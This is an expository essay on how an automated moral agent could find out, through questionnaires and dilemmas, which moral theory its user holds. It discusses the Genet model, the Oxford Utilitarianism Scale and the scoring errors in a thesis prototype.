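# Finding out which moral theory a person holds, for an automated moral agent, without using philosophical terms

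## The problem and the terms it needs

An automated moral agent (some papers write "artificial moral agent") is a computer system that makes morally significant decisions on someone's behalf. Many designs have the system follow a moral theory, a general account of what makes actions right or wrong, and a few let the user choose the theory. Theory elicitation, or theory extraction, means working out from a person's answers which moral theory they hold, without asking them to name it.

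Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, illustrate the choice between moral theories with a kitchen robot. Its owner is obese and unhappy and asks for another batch of chocolate muffins. Under egoism, the right act is the one that serves the agent's own interest, and the agent here is the owner, for whom the robot acts. An egoist robot bakes the muffins because they will please the owner, if only for a while. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian robot refuses because a heavier owner means higher healthcare costs for society.

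If the manufacturer builds in one theory, people who hold the other will object to what the robot does. This is the main reason Rautenbach and Keet want the user to choose. They also argue that a theory takes less storage than a list of a person's moral opinions. Those opinions range from "treat others as you want them to treat you" to a view on up to which week of pregnancy abortion is permissible, and a full set might take up gigabytes per person. A theory fits into a few kilobytes and also covers cases that nobody thought to list.

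They also write that no earlier designer had considered more than one theory for the same machine, which is slightly too strong. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 48 designs and found that about half drew on a single type of theory and about a quarter combined several. Four were configurable, but the choice falls to whoever implements the system, who may not be the person who lives with it.

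Letting users choose a machine's moral theory can lead to bad outcomes, as in one of Rautenbach and Keet's own examples. A smart home detects violence between the parents of a family. It may call the police if it acts for the family, but it may decide not to if it acts for the abusive husband. They use the case to argue that a machine needs a record of whom it acts for. But even a perfect tool for finding out a user's moral theory would not prevent the bad outcome, since the husband may really be an egoist.

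Most users could not make the choice anyway. In *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users' Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, a master's thesis that Keet supervised, Seakgwa (2024) points out that few people know the terms moral philosophers use for the options. An owner choosing between "egoism" and "Kantianism" on a menu may have firm views about muffins but not know which entry fits them. Users therefore need a tool that asks ordinary questions and works out the entry from their answers.

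Such a tool can work only if the person holds a moral theory. Rautenbach and Keet assume that everyone lives by some set of principles, even those who are unaware of it. Slavkovik (2022), however, writes in *Automating Moral Reasoning*, a tutorial for students of artificial intelligence, that people typically make moral decisions without following a specific theory, using a sense of right and wrong that they have built up over years of dealing with others. Her description leaves open whether they have a hidden theory, and some psychologists doubt that most people have a single one.

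If people manage without a theory, a machine might too. It could learn from examples of right and wrong decisions, which the field calls a bottom-up approach. One drawback, according to Slavkovik, is that somebody has to supply the examples. Another is that testers have no clear standard for judging the resulting decisions, whereas they can at least check a machine that follows a theory against that theory. Seakgwa objects that a machine without a theory may still act in ways its user rejects. That is true, but so will a machine with the wrong theory, so the case for theories depends heavily on eliciting the user's theory correctly.

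### The four theories in everyday words

Rautenbach and Keet work with four theories. Two of them judge an act by its consequences:

- **Utilitarianism.** Do whatever leaves everyone, taken together, best off. Your own family's happiness weighs no more than a stranger's, and you should break a rule whenever breaking it leads to a better result.
- **Egoism.** Do whatever is best for you. In the plain-language version that Seakgwa took from earlier work and put to participants, this means best over the long run, so smoking and betting all your money at the racetrack are wrong even if you enjoy them.

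The other two judge the act itself:

- **Divine command theory.** Do what God commands and avoid what God forbids; anything else is permissible. Rautenbach and Keet use a Christian version that rests on the Ten Commandments.
- **Kantianism.** Act only in ways that you could want everybody to act, and never treat a person merely as a tool for your own ends. This is Immanuel Kant's version of deontology, the broader view that some acts are forbidden or required whatever their results.

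A verdict is a judgement on one case, and people who hold different moral theories can reach the same one. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, and a deontologist approves because we have a duty to help people in distress. Someone who says only that the woman did right therefore reveals very little about their theory. An elicitation tool needs to either use cases on which the theories disagree or ask for reasons.

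The opposite difficulty is that the same theory can lead a robot to grant one harmful request and refuse another. In another of Rautenbach and Keet's examples, Mia, an alcoholic whose injury has left her dependent on a care robot, gets very drunk and tells the robot to bring her more alcohol. The egoist robot refuses, partly because more alcohol would harm her body, even though it bakes the muffins in the earlier example. The difference depends mostly on how far ahead the robot looks, and Rautenbach and Keet treat that time frame as a matter for the reasoning software rather than part of the theory. Under the long-run wording that Seakgwa used, an egoist robot would probably refuse the muffins too. Knowing that a user is an egoist is therefore less useful for predicting the robot's behaviour than the muffin example suggests.

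### The switch and the footbridge

Much of the research on elicitation uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Two of these dilemmas appear very often.

In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers on the track ahead. You can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead.

In the footbridge case, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and you are standing on a footbridge over the track with one other person. You can push that person off the bridge, which will stop the trolley and save the five but kill the person you push.

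Rautenbach and Keet apply all four theories to a version of the switch in which an automated system controls the points for a train company. The utilitarian system diverts the train because one death is better than five. The egoist system also diverts it, because five deaths would make a worse headline than one and hurt profits more. The system that follows divine command theory does not divert the train, because doing so would break the commandment against killing. The Kantian system does not divert it either, because the company would then be using the worker as a means of saving the others.

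That last verdict is open to dispute. The worker's presence does not help save the five, who would survive equally well if the side track were empty. On the footbridge, the pushed person's body stops the trolley, so it is much harder to deny that the person is being used. A Kantian could therefore throw the switch and refuse to push. A tool whose scoring rule copied Rautenbach and Keet's verdicts would count this person's answer to the switch case as evidence against Kantianism. Even if their verdicts are right, the switch case only divides the four theories into two pairs. It does not distinguish a utilitarian from an egoist, or a Kantian from a believer in divine commands.

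### Genet, a format for storing a theory

Rautenbach and Keet's model has the name Genet, from "General Ethical Theory". It is a format in which a machine can read a theory, and it contains no reasoning software of its own. It has three layers, which resemble a blank form, the same form with some boxes already printed in, and a completed copy:

1. The **general class** lists the attributes that any theory has, without values.
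2. A **base theory**, such as utilitarianism, fills in the attributes that define it.
3. A **theory instance** is the version that one person, family or business holds, with the remaining boxes filled in.

Three attributes do most of the moral work. One states whether consequences decide if an act is right, and takes the value true or false. Another lists who counts, out of four kinds: humans, other animals, nature and other sentient beings. The last is a collection of principles, and each principle has three parts: a kind of act or outcome, a mark for good or bad, and the people it concerns (the agent, others, or both). The commandment against lying becomes "lie, bad, others". The four base theories have these values:

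| | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Divine command theory | Kantianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences decide | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Who counts | Humans | Humans | Humans, other animals, nature | Humans |
| Principles | Satisfying five human needs is good, for everyone | Satisfying the same five needs is good, for the agent alone | Respecting parents is good; blasphemy, killing, adultery, theft and lying are bad | Acting as everyone could act is good; treating people as mere means is bad |

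The five needs come from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy and include bodily needs, safety, love and esteem. Users can edit the principles of some base theories. A utilitarian may remove a need but not add one, so a user who does not want love counted as a need can leave it out. A believer in divine commands may add rules, because Christian denominations differ, but may not remove any, and a Kantian may not change any principles.

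The remaining attributes concern the individual user. The record names the agent, who can be a person, a family or a business but never the machine, so that somebody remains responsible for what the machine does. It also holds two "influence thresholds", percentages that set how much weight a request keeps when the person making it is drunk or medicated, or is under outside strain such as a bereavement. At 100 the request keeps its full weight whatever the influence, and at 0 any influence reduces it.

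Here is the record that Rautenbach and Keet give for Mia, assuming she is a Kantian. The original is a short file in XML, a text format that programs can read.

| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Instance name | Mia's Kantianism |
| Base theory | Kantianism |
| Consequences decide | False |
| Agent | Mia |
| Who counts | Human |
| Influence thresholds | External 0, substance 50 |
| Principle | "universallyWillable": good, concerns all |
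| Principle | "mereMeans": bad, concerns all |

With this record, the robot reasons differently about Mia's drink and tests refusal against both principles. Refusal passes the test of universal willability, but Rautenbach and Keet argue that the robot would be treating Mia as a means to its own end of healing her, which the other principle forbids, so the Kantian robot pours the drink. Their argument doesn't use the substance threshold, although a very drunk Mia would presumably be past it, and they leave designers to decide how the thresholds enter into the reasoning. It is doubtful that Kant would have agreed. But in this design, if an elicitation tool wrongly labelled an egoist Mia as a Kantian, the robot would give her a drink that it would have refused her under the correct label.

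### What the record demands of elicitation

People without philosophical training are unlikely to give the value "universallyWillable" themselves, so the tool classifies them under a base theory, which fills in the moral attributes of the record by default. Seakgwa's thesis covers only this classification, not the agent, the thresholds or any edits to the principles. The output has to be one label, because Genet cannot represent a profile such as "60% utilitarian, 40% Kantian" or a ranking of principles. In an example from Rautenbach and Keet, an axe murderer asks a Christian where his mother is, and the Christian must either lie or let her die. A system using Genet as it stands can only report that two principles conflict.

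The layers suggest a quick way to find the label. Rautenbach and Keet imagine a user who cares more about intentions than about consequences, which rules out utilitarianism and egoism. The user is also not a theist, which rules out divine command theory and leaves Kantianism. Two questions are enough to reach Kantianism by elimination, but neither is about universal rules or using people as means. An atheist who simply believes that promises and property are sacred would therefore receive the same two principles as Mia.

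The plain-language statements that Seakgwa put to participants raise a similar problem. The deontology statement describes moral rules that each person must obey whatever the outcome, but it mentions neither of Kant's tests. The utilitarian statement counts the welfare of "all sentient beings", including animals, while Genet's utilitarian record counts only humans. A person could fully agree with either statement and still get a record that misdescribes what they agreed to.

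Such errors would also last. Genet does not allow changes to a record while the machine is running, and Rautenbach and Keet advise designers to make it difficult to switch theories. They argue that people's values rarely change and that a small alteration can have drastic effects. In the trolley case, for example, flipping the consequences attribute can mean four more deaths. The advice is sensible if the original classification was right.

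Virtue ethics is a major moral theory, but it hardly fits the record. It judges an act by the character it displays, so a virtue ethicist would praise the woman on the subway for her benevolence and courage. Genet requires at least one principle, and each principle must pick out a kind of act or outcome as good or bad. Seakgwa notes that virtue ethics has no explicit principles to enter. For a related reason, Rautenbach and Keet drop the last of the Ten Commandments from their model, since it prohibits a desire and Genet covers only actions. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no machine that relied on virtue ethics alone, and suggest that a theory about character is difficult to interpret in an application. Slavkovik thinks virtue ethics is not necessarily unsuited to machines and cites a published argument for implementing it. So the obstacle may be Genet's format more than machines themselves.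 A user who judges right and wrong mainly by asking what a decent person would do will still get one of the four available labels, and none of them will fit well.

### Nine requirements for an elicitation tool

Seakgwa sets out nine properties that a tool for Genet must have. They fall into four groups.

To be accurate, the tool must be valid and reliable, meaning that it finds the theory a user actually holds and finds the same one each time. The classification must also hold beyond the tool's own questions, because the machine will face situations they don't cover. The questions must not contain features that the tool does not measure. For example, a scenario that involves killing someone should not hint at the victim's age, sex, race, wealth, health, occupation, family or criminal record, since any of these might sway the answer for reasons unrelated to the user's theory.

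**Ease of use.** People must be able to use the tool without training in philosophy or anything else. Its questions must be simple and unambiguous. Simplicity also improves accuracy, because the fewer features a scenario has, the easier it is to tell which of them the user is responding to.

The tool's output must fit the categories in Genet's record: whether consequences decide, who counts, and which principles apply. Seakgwa rejects an existing questionnaire, the Philosophical Inventory, largely because it sorts people into pragmatic, idealist and existential outlooks, which Genet has no categories for. The tool must also distinguish several theories, since a test that could only separate utilitarians from everybody else would leave three of the four base theories indistinguishable.

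The tool must run with no human input except the user's answers. It must also be relatively easy to extend, so that when somebody adds a fifth theory to Genet, the tool can learn to recognise it.

These demands conflict. If questions are added for a fifth theory, a specialist in psychological testing has to check again whether the whole set still measures what it should. Seakgwa acknowledges the conflict and considers it a drawback of questionnaires. Scenarios without any distracting detail may also be so unrealistic that the answers don't apply in a real kitchen.

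When Seakgwa's thesis compares existing methods, it scores them only on the list's requirements for fit, automation and extension. It assumes that they already meet the accuracy and ease-of-use requirements because they suit ordinary people. Suiting ordinary people may make a method easy to use, but it is weak evidence that the method finds the right theory. Only a test can establish that, and Seakgwa later ran a small trial of three tools.

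### How researchers judge a tool

Validity is the degree to which a tool measures what it is meant to measure. A questionnaire meant to identify utilitarians has low validity if it instead picks out people who are not much bothered by harm to others. No tool can observe a person's theory directly, so researchers check validity by comparing the tool's results with something else, such as the person's verdicts on new cases or their agreement with a plain description of the theory. These measures also have weaknesses, so a poor match may be due to a problem with either the tool or the measure it is compared with.

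Reliability is the degree to which a tool gives consistent results across its items or across occasions. A tool is unreliable if it labels someone a Kantian on Monday and an egoist on Friday when the person's views haven't changed. A consistent tool can still be useless, such as a program that calls every user a utilitarian.

The correlation coefficient, usually Pearson's *r*, expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1. For scores *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the formula is

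$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Suppose four people score 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a utilitarianism questionnaire, and rate their agreement with a plain description of utilitarianism at 1, 3, 3 and 5. The means are 4 and 3. The products of each person's two deviations from these means add up to 8, and the squared deviations add up to 10 for the questionnaire and 8 for the ratings. The correlation *r* is therefore 8 divided by the square root of 80, or about 0.89. In this invented group, questionnaire scores are strongly correlated with agreement.

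Real correlations in this field tend to be far weaker. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so an *r* of 0.4 accounts for only 16%, too little to classify individuals with any confidence. Sample size matters just as much. The usual check is the *p*-value, the probability of getting a correlation at least as strong in a sample if the two things are unrelated in the wider population. With only three people, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.94, positive or negative, more than a fifth of the time (assuming scores that follow a bell curve), so a high *r* from a tiny group may be due to chance.

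Cronbach's alpha measures whether the items of a questionnaire hang together, so that people who score high on one tend to score high on the rest. For *k* items it compares the variances of the single items with the variance of people's total scores:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the totals}}\right)$$

If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals is about equal to the sum of the item variances, and alpha is close to 0. If each person answers the items similarly, the totals vary much more and alpha approaches 1. For example, suppose four people answer three questions about egoism with 1, 2, 1; 2, 2, 3; 4, 3, 4; and 5, 5, 4. The item variances add up to 7.33 and the totals (4, 7, 11 and 14) have a variance of 19.33, so alpha is 0.93. Researchers commonly look for an alpha of 0.7 or more.

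Asking the same question in eight slightly different ways easily produces a high alpha, even if it was the wrong question. Seakgwa defines reliability as similar results over repeated sessions with the same user, and this is the kind that matters for a machine that will act on one stored record for years. Alpha cannot measure it because alpha comes from a single session, so the same people have to answer again later.

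## Questionnaires written in everyday language

Psychologists usually measure a moral outlook with a scale, a list of short statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A person's score is the average of their ratings, counted as numbers. Some statements, called reverse items, contradict the outlook, so agreeing with them should lower the score. If ratings run from 1 to 7, the scorer usually replaces an answer *x* to a reverse item with 8 − *x*, so a 7 becomes a 1 and a neutral 4 stays a 4.

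Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, advise against describing each theory in a paragraph and asking people which one they accept, though this would be quicker. People often cannot tell which considerations drive their own judgements. Promoting everyone's happiness also sounds attractive until they notice that it may require killing one patient and using his organs to save five. People who endorse utilitarian principles in the abstract do not usually reject the opposing ones. A scale therefore asks about narrower matters, such as kidney donation, torture and charity, and infers the outlook from the pattern of answers.

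### Building the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They first collected more than 200 items from earlier psychological studies, but most were variants of the switch and footbridge dilemmas. They added statements from the writings of utilitarians and their critics, then removed duplicates and unclear items, which left 94. Eleven moral philosophers rated how well each item would separate utilitarian from non-utilitarian views. They included Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian, and philosophers who reject every theory that judges acts by their consequences. The team then reworded many items and dropped the least useful, leaving 77.

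The team next tested which statements ordinary people treat as belonging together. They recruited 1,009 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to rate the 77 statements from 1 to 7, and kept 960 after excluding repeat entries and people who failed attention checks. They then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Each statement receives a loading on each group, a number showing how closely its ratings follow those of the group. The team discarded statements with weak loadings over ten rounds, which left 35 statements in four groups.

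Eleven of these items concerned impartial beneficence, concern for everyone's good without favouring oneself or those close to one. Nine concerned instrumental harm, the willingness to accept harm to some people as a means to a greater good. Ten dealt with traditional morality, including deserved punishment, sexual wrongs and rules that nobody may ever break. The last five dealt with lying and promises.

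Kahane and colleagues dropped the items on lying and promises because few people of any outlook think that lying is always wrong, and because the group fitted the data poorly. They shortened the other three groups to fifteen items in all, and only then dropped traditional morality. Their reasons were partly statistical, but they also noted that many people who reject old rules about sex and punishment are libertarians or believers in individual rights, who are firmly non-utilitarian. That left nine items, paraphrased here:

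| Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|
| A person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency | Harming an innocent person is right if several others can be helped in no other way |
| We should feel obliged to donate a kidney to someone who needs one | A short period of political oppression is justified if only that will secure the people's well-being |
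| We should care equally about all human beings and not favour those close to us | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if it will stop a bomb that would kill hundreds |
| Failing to help is as wrong as actively doing harm | The death of innocents as collateral damage is sometimes necessary to save more people |
| Keeping money one doesn't need is wrong if an effective charity could use it | |

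Before the questionnaire was shortened, Cronbach's alpha was 0.81 for the eleven beneficence items and 0.79 for the nine harm items. The published loadings of the final items imply values of about 0.73 and 0.75, above the usual minimum of 0.7. None of the three studies in the paper tested the same people twice, so they don't show whether a person's score would stay the same for as long as a machine stored it.

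Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2018) tell users on the scoring sheet of *OUS English Original* to compute a separate mean for each part. A combined mean can hide opposite views, as two invented respondents show. Anna answers the five beneficence items with 6, 5, 6, 4 and 5, and the four harm items with 2, 1, 3 and 2, so her means are 5.2 and 2.0. Ben answers the beneficence items with 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2, and gives every harm item a 6, so his means are 2.0 and 6.0. Anna would go a long way to help strangers but would not torture anyone, and Ben is close to the opposite. Yet each has a total of 34 and a combined mean of 3.8.

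### How well the scores match other measures

To test validity, Kahane and colleagues gave the scale to 282 new participants, also from Mechanical Turk. The participants rated their agreement with a plain description of utilitarianism, the same one that Seakgwa later used. They also judged three sacrificial dilemmas modelled on the footbridge, and three "greater good" dilemmas in which someone puts themselves or their country ahead of the good of all. These are the correlations, with the signs arranged so that a positive number always means that higher scorers gave more utilitarian answers:

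| | Whole scale | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the plain description | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.13 or 0.16 (the paper gives both) |
| Approval of the sacrifice | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Utilitarian answer to the greater-good dilemmas | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Every correlation is in the expected direction, but most are weak. The whole scale accounts for about 12% of the variation in agreement with the plain description. The strongest correlation, 0.50 between the beneficence items and the greater-good verdicts, corresponds to 25%, probably in part because both sets of questions ask about giving things up for strangers. But agreement with the plain description correlated with those verdicts at only 0.27, so the indirect questions predicted them better than asking people about the theory outright did. This is some support for using a questionnaire instead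 of a menu.

The scale did much better with experts. Kahane and colleagues recruited 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy through the mailing lists of ethics centres, some of which lean towards utilitarianism and some against it. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how close their view was to classical utilitarianism, and these ratings correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the whole scale. *The Disunity of Utilitarian Psychology*, a blog post by Kahane, Everett and colleagues, adds that Singer took the test and scored high, although he had helped to review its items.

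These results show that the statements capture what utilitarians believe. They are weaker evidence that the scale can classify someone who has never heard of utilitarianism, because utilitarian philosophers know which answers their theory requires. Kahane and colleagues remark that nobody needs a scale to find out an expert's view, because the expert can be asked directly.

Few ordinary people scored high. The average was 3.58 in the sample of 960 and 3.50 in the sample of 282, both on the "disagree" side of the midpoint of 4. About a quarter of each sample scored above 4, and only 5% of the first and 4% of the second scored 5 or more. If a tool labels a large share of its users as utilitarians, then either its users are unusual or its threshold is low.

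### The dispute over the two parts

Kahane and colleagues hold that impartial beneficence and instrumental harm are separate tendencies in ordinary people, even though utilitarianism requires both. Scores on the two correlated at only 0.04 in the larger sample and 0.14 in the smaller one, against 0.75 among the philosophers. They also related differently to charitable giving and psychopathic traits. Participants imagined receiving a $100 bonus that they could keep or give to a charity for poor countries, and their employer would double any donation. People with higher beneficence scores said they would give more (a correlation of 0.40), while harm scores were almost unrelated to giving (0.03). Psychopathic traits correlated with harm at 0.30 and with beneficence at −0.09.

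They also argue from the very bad fit of a statistical model with a single underlying outlook, which scored 0.29 on an index where 0.95 or more counts as good. This does not show that the nine final items need two scores, because the model covered fifteen items, including six about traditional morality that are not in the final scale. The near-zero correlation between the two parts is better evidence.

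*Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* (Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues, 2018) challenges the view that people who accept a sacrifice are not concerned for the greater good. It uses process dissociation, a method that separates a person's reluctance to cause harm from the weight they give to saving more lives. Antisocial people were less reluctant to cause harm but gave no more weight to saving lives. On this account, accepting sacrifice is linked to psychopathy because some people are only weakly reluctant to cause harm, and ordinary people who accept a sacrifice often do care about those it would save. Seakgwa goes further and concludes that, because answers about sacrifice predict impartial beneficence, the Oxford scale needs no separate parts.

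One result from Kahane and colleagues fits the objection. People who scored high on beneficence were also more willing to accept the sacrifices (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation for harm was higher (0.32), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They call the link with beneficence puzzling because their earlier work had found none. They suggest the wording may have mattered, because the new dilemmas asked what a man called Adam should do, while the old ones asked "should you".

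Their paper also replies to the process-dissociation approach, which other researchers introduced in 2013. Almost every moral view favours saving five people over one when other things are equal, including views based entirely on duties, since these usually include a duty to rescue. Utilitarianism differs in claiming that a stranger's good matters as much as your own or your child's, and that no other consideration counts. The usual dilemmas cannot test this, because everyone at risk is a stranger and the person choosing gives up nothing.

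The reply seems right about elicitation. Conway and colleagues may well be correct about why people accept sacrifices, and the answers are utilitarian if "utilitarian" means only "favours the greater good in this case". But a designer also needs to know how a user would want a machine to treat strangers, family and money. Anna and Ben might both have benevolent motives and still want very different machines, so the objection does not justify merging the parts.

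### Scales for divine commands, egoism and ethical positions

For divine command theory, Seakgwa used a five-item scale that Simpson, Piazza and Rios (2016) validated in *Belief in divine moral authority*. People rate each item from 1 to 9. One reverse-scored item from this line of work is the statement that a person can live righteously without knowing God's laws. A believer in divine commands could consistently agree, since someone who has never heard of the commandments may keep them all by accident. The item measures whether respondents think people need God to know what is right, whereas the theory is about what makes it right. The two beliefs probably go together in most people, so the scale may still work reasonably well as a rough measure. A high score also does not identify the believer's religion, so it cannot show whether the Christian list of rules in Genet's existing record fits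 that person.

The egoism scale comes from *Egoism: Concept, measurement and implications for deviance* (Weigel, Hessing and Elffers, 1999). As its title suggests, the paper treats egoism as a trait that might help explain rule-breaking. The scale has twenty items, rated from 1 to 5. The first item is that it is better to be humble and honest than important and dishonest, and disagreement counts towards egoism.

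Such items probably do not measure egoism as a moral theory. An egoist could agree that honesty is better, on the grounds that dishonest people tend to be found out. Someone else might disagree out of ambition but feel guilty about it, which implies a standard of right and wrong other than self-interest. A cynical statement such as "most people would cheat if they could get away with it" (an invented example) is a claim about how people behave, so a Kantian with a low opinion of people could agree with it. High scores on cynical or ruthless items may identify people who act selfishly or expect others to, but a machine should follow egoism only for people who think selfishness is right.

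Forsyth (1980), in *A Taxonomy of Ethical Ideologies*, sorted people along different lines. Ten items of his Ethics Position Questionnaire measure idealism, roughly the belief that one should never harm others and that good results do not require it. Another ten measure relativism, the belief that moral rules vary with the situation and the society. High and low scores combine into four positions:

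| | High relativism | Low relativism |
|---|---|---|
| **High idealism** | Situationist | Absolutist |
| **Low idealism** | Subjectivist | Exceptionist |

Absolutists loosely resemble deontologists, exceptionists resemble utilitarians and subjectivists resemble egoists, though these matches are also loose. A subjectivist may think morality is a matter of personal opinion without thinking that self-interest makes acts right. Genet also has no attribute for relativism. The questionnaire is useful for describing people's attitudes to moral rules, but turning its results into one of Genet's four labels would take a good deal of guesswork.

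It also matters where a scale was tested. Seakgwa notes that the scales in the questionnaire prototype were validated on North Americans and Europeans and may not be valid for South Africans, the prototype's likely users. Translation would not solve the whole problem, because the prototype's scales leave out some outlooks. Seakgwa cites a 2019 paper by Molose, Thomas and Goldman on developing a scale for Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that places great weight on community and shared humanity. A user who holds that view could answer all the prototype's questions honestly and still receive one of four labels, none of which covers it.

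### From three scores to one label

Genet needs a single label, so Seakgwa's prototype has to compare scores from scales of different lengths. It asks all 34 items from the Oxford, divine authority and egoism scales. It merges the two parts of the Oxford scale, averages the answers to each scale, and converts each average into a percentage:

$$\text{percentage} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average answer}}{\text{highest possible answer}}$$

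The thresholds are 50% for utilitarianism, 50% for divine command theory and 25% for egoism. Seakgwa set the egoism threshold lower because people tend to score low on that scale. The rules also compare the percentages with one another. A user who scores below the threshold on the Oxford scale, and is not classified as a divine command theorist or an egoist, counts as a deontologist.

User 15 in Seakgwa's trial scored 40 of 63 possible points on the Oxford scale, an average of 4.44 out of 7, or 63.49%. The user also scored 34% for egoism and 8.89% for divine command theory. These scores passed the thresholds for both utilitarianism and egoism, but the utilitarian percentage was the highest, so the prototype labelled the user "utilitarian".

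The conversion contains two mistakes. One is that the lowest possible answer is 1, so the percentages do not start at zero. Somebody who gives a neutral 4 to every Oxford item gets 4/7, or 57%, and passes the 50% threshold without agreeing to anything. In fact, an average of 3.5 is enough to reach 50%, and 3.50 was the average in Kahane and colleagues' smaller sample. If scores spread evenly around that average, about half of those Americans would pass the threshold, whereas only about a quarter were above the scale's real midpoint. The correct conversion subtracts the lowest answer first:

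$$\text{percentage} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

The other mistake is that the prototype subtracts the answer to a reverse item from the total instead of reflecting it. On a 9-point scale, reflection would add 10 − *x* to the total and subtraction adds −*x*, so each reverse item makes the total 10 points too low whatever the answer. User 15's score of 8.89% shows the effect. It amounts to 4 points out of 45, but five answers of at least 1 can't add up to less than 5 unless something is subtracted. On the 5-point egoism scale, each reverse item makes the total 6 points too low. The error is the same for everyone, so it doesn't change how users rank on a single scale or how their scores correlate with other measures. But it does change which of a user's three percentages is highest, which determines the label.

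The next table corrects both mistakes for user 15 and for user 17, whom the prototype also labelled a utilitarian. It assumes that the divine authority and egoism scales each have only one reverse item. The Oxford scale has none.

| | User 15, prototype | User 15, corrected | User 17, prototype | User 17, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 63.49% | 57.4% | 58.73% | 51.9% |
| Divine command theory | 8.89% | 22.5% | 37.78% | 55.0% |
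| Egoism | 34.00% | 25.0% | 57.00% | 53.8% |

User 15 is still classified as a utilitarian, at least on this assumption. Each further reverse item on the egoism scale would add 7.5 points to the corrected egoism score, and egoism would rank first if there were six reverse items in total. For user 17, the correction moves utilitarianism from first place to last. This user's original utilitarian label was based on a score of 37 out of 63, one point more than a person would get by answering "neither agree nor disagree" nine times.

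The percentages would not be fully comparable even if the arithmetic were correct. It is much easier to agree that honesty is overrated than that innocent people may be tortured, so 55% on one scale can express a stronger commitment than 55% on another. Comparing each user with other people on the same scale would be fairer. User 15's average of 4.44 is about one standard deviation above the mean in both American samples, so this user would score higher than roughly five in six people if the scores follow a bell curve. This supports the label better than the 63.49% does, although someone can be more utilitarian than most people without being a utilitarian.

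Seakgwa suggests another improvement, which is to assign a label only if the top score leads the next one by a set margin. User 17's lead was less than two points even before correction, so with a margin of, say, five points, the tool would have assigned no label. That would have been better for a machine that will act on the label for years.

### Why a low score does not make someone a deontologist

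The prototype has no scale for deontology, so it uses a rule from Kahane and colleagues, who in one analysis divided their 282 participants at the midpoint of each part of the Oxford scale. They called the 50 people who scored high on both parts "utilitarians" and the 118 who scored low on both "deontologists". Another 67 scored high only on beneficence and 47 only on harm. The labels were meant to make the results easier to read, and Kahane and colleagues warn against treating them as firm categories. The prototype merges the two parts, which makes the rule even cruder because the 114 people in the mixed groups, 40% of the sample, would have to be classed as either utilitarians or deontologists.

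The larger problem is that people can disagree with utilitarian statements for many reasons. An egoist sees no reason to give away a kidney. A devoted parent may refuse to treat strangers' children as equal to her own without believing in any absolute rule. A virtue ethicist may reject torture as cruel. Even a rule utilitarian, who follows the rules that would produce the most well-being if widely adopted, could reject torture and political oppression and so score low. Kahane and colleagues state that their scale ranks people by how utilitarian they are but does not distinguish between ways of rejecting utilitarianism.

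Deontologists may also score high on beneficence. Kant demanded equal respect for all rational beings, so a Kantian might agree that we should care about everyone equally. Such a person would differ from many utilitarians mainly on harm, and merging the beneficence and harm scores loses that difference.

To identify deontologists, a questionnaire must ask whether people share deontologists' beliefs. The traditional-morality items that Kahane and colleagues dropped would help somewhat, since one of them states that some moral rules hold however good the results of breaking them would be. But religious people tended to agree with these items as a group (a correlation of 0.48 with religiosity), so the group would do little to distinguish Kantians from believers in divine commands. A tool for Genet would also need statements that express Kant's two tests in ordinary words.

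## Dilemmas and thought experiments

People can give a verdict on one dilemma without having any general view on absolute rules or the greater good. Most of the difficulty is in connecting that verdict with a moral theory.

### What one verdict can show

A person's answer to a dilemma counts against every theory that predicts a different answer, but it cannot separate theories that predict the same one. Rautenbach and Keet's train case splits the four theories into two pairs, so either answer rules out one pair. Identifying one theory out of four therefore takes at least two yes-or-no cases, and two are enough only if the second case separates the two theories in each pair.

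Rautenbach and Keet work through two more cases. In one, Mia asks the robot for another drink. She is the only person affected, so the utilitarian robot refuses, as the egoist robot does. The Ten Commandments do not mention drunkenness or obeying orders, so under divine command theory the robot may serve or refuse her. In the other case, a smart home acting for a whole family detects the teenage daughter smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The smart home can inform the police, her parents, the girl herself or nobody.

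| | Utilitarianism | Egoism | Divine command theory | Kantianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway train | Divert | Divert | Do not divert | Do not divert |
| Mia's drink | Refuse | Refuse | Either | Serve |
| Marijuana | Tell the police | Tell the parents | Tell the police | Tell the police |

These three cases nearly separate all four theories. Only someone with an egoist theory would go to the parents instead of the police. Of the rest, only a utilitarian would divert the train. Of those who would leave the train alone, anyone who would refuse Mia the drink must believe in divine commands, but someone who would serve her could believe in divine commands or hold the fourth theory.

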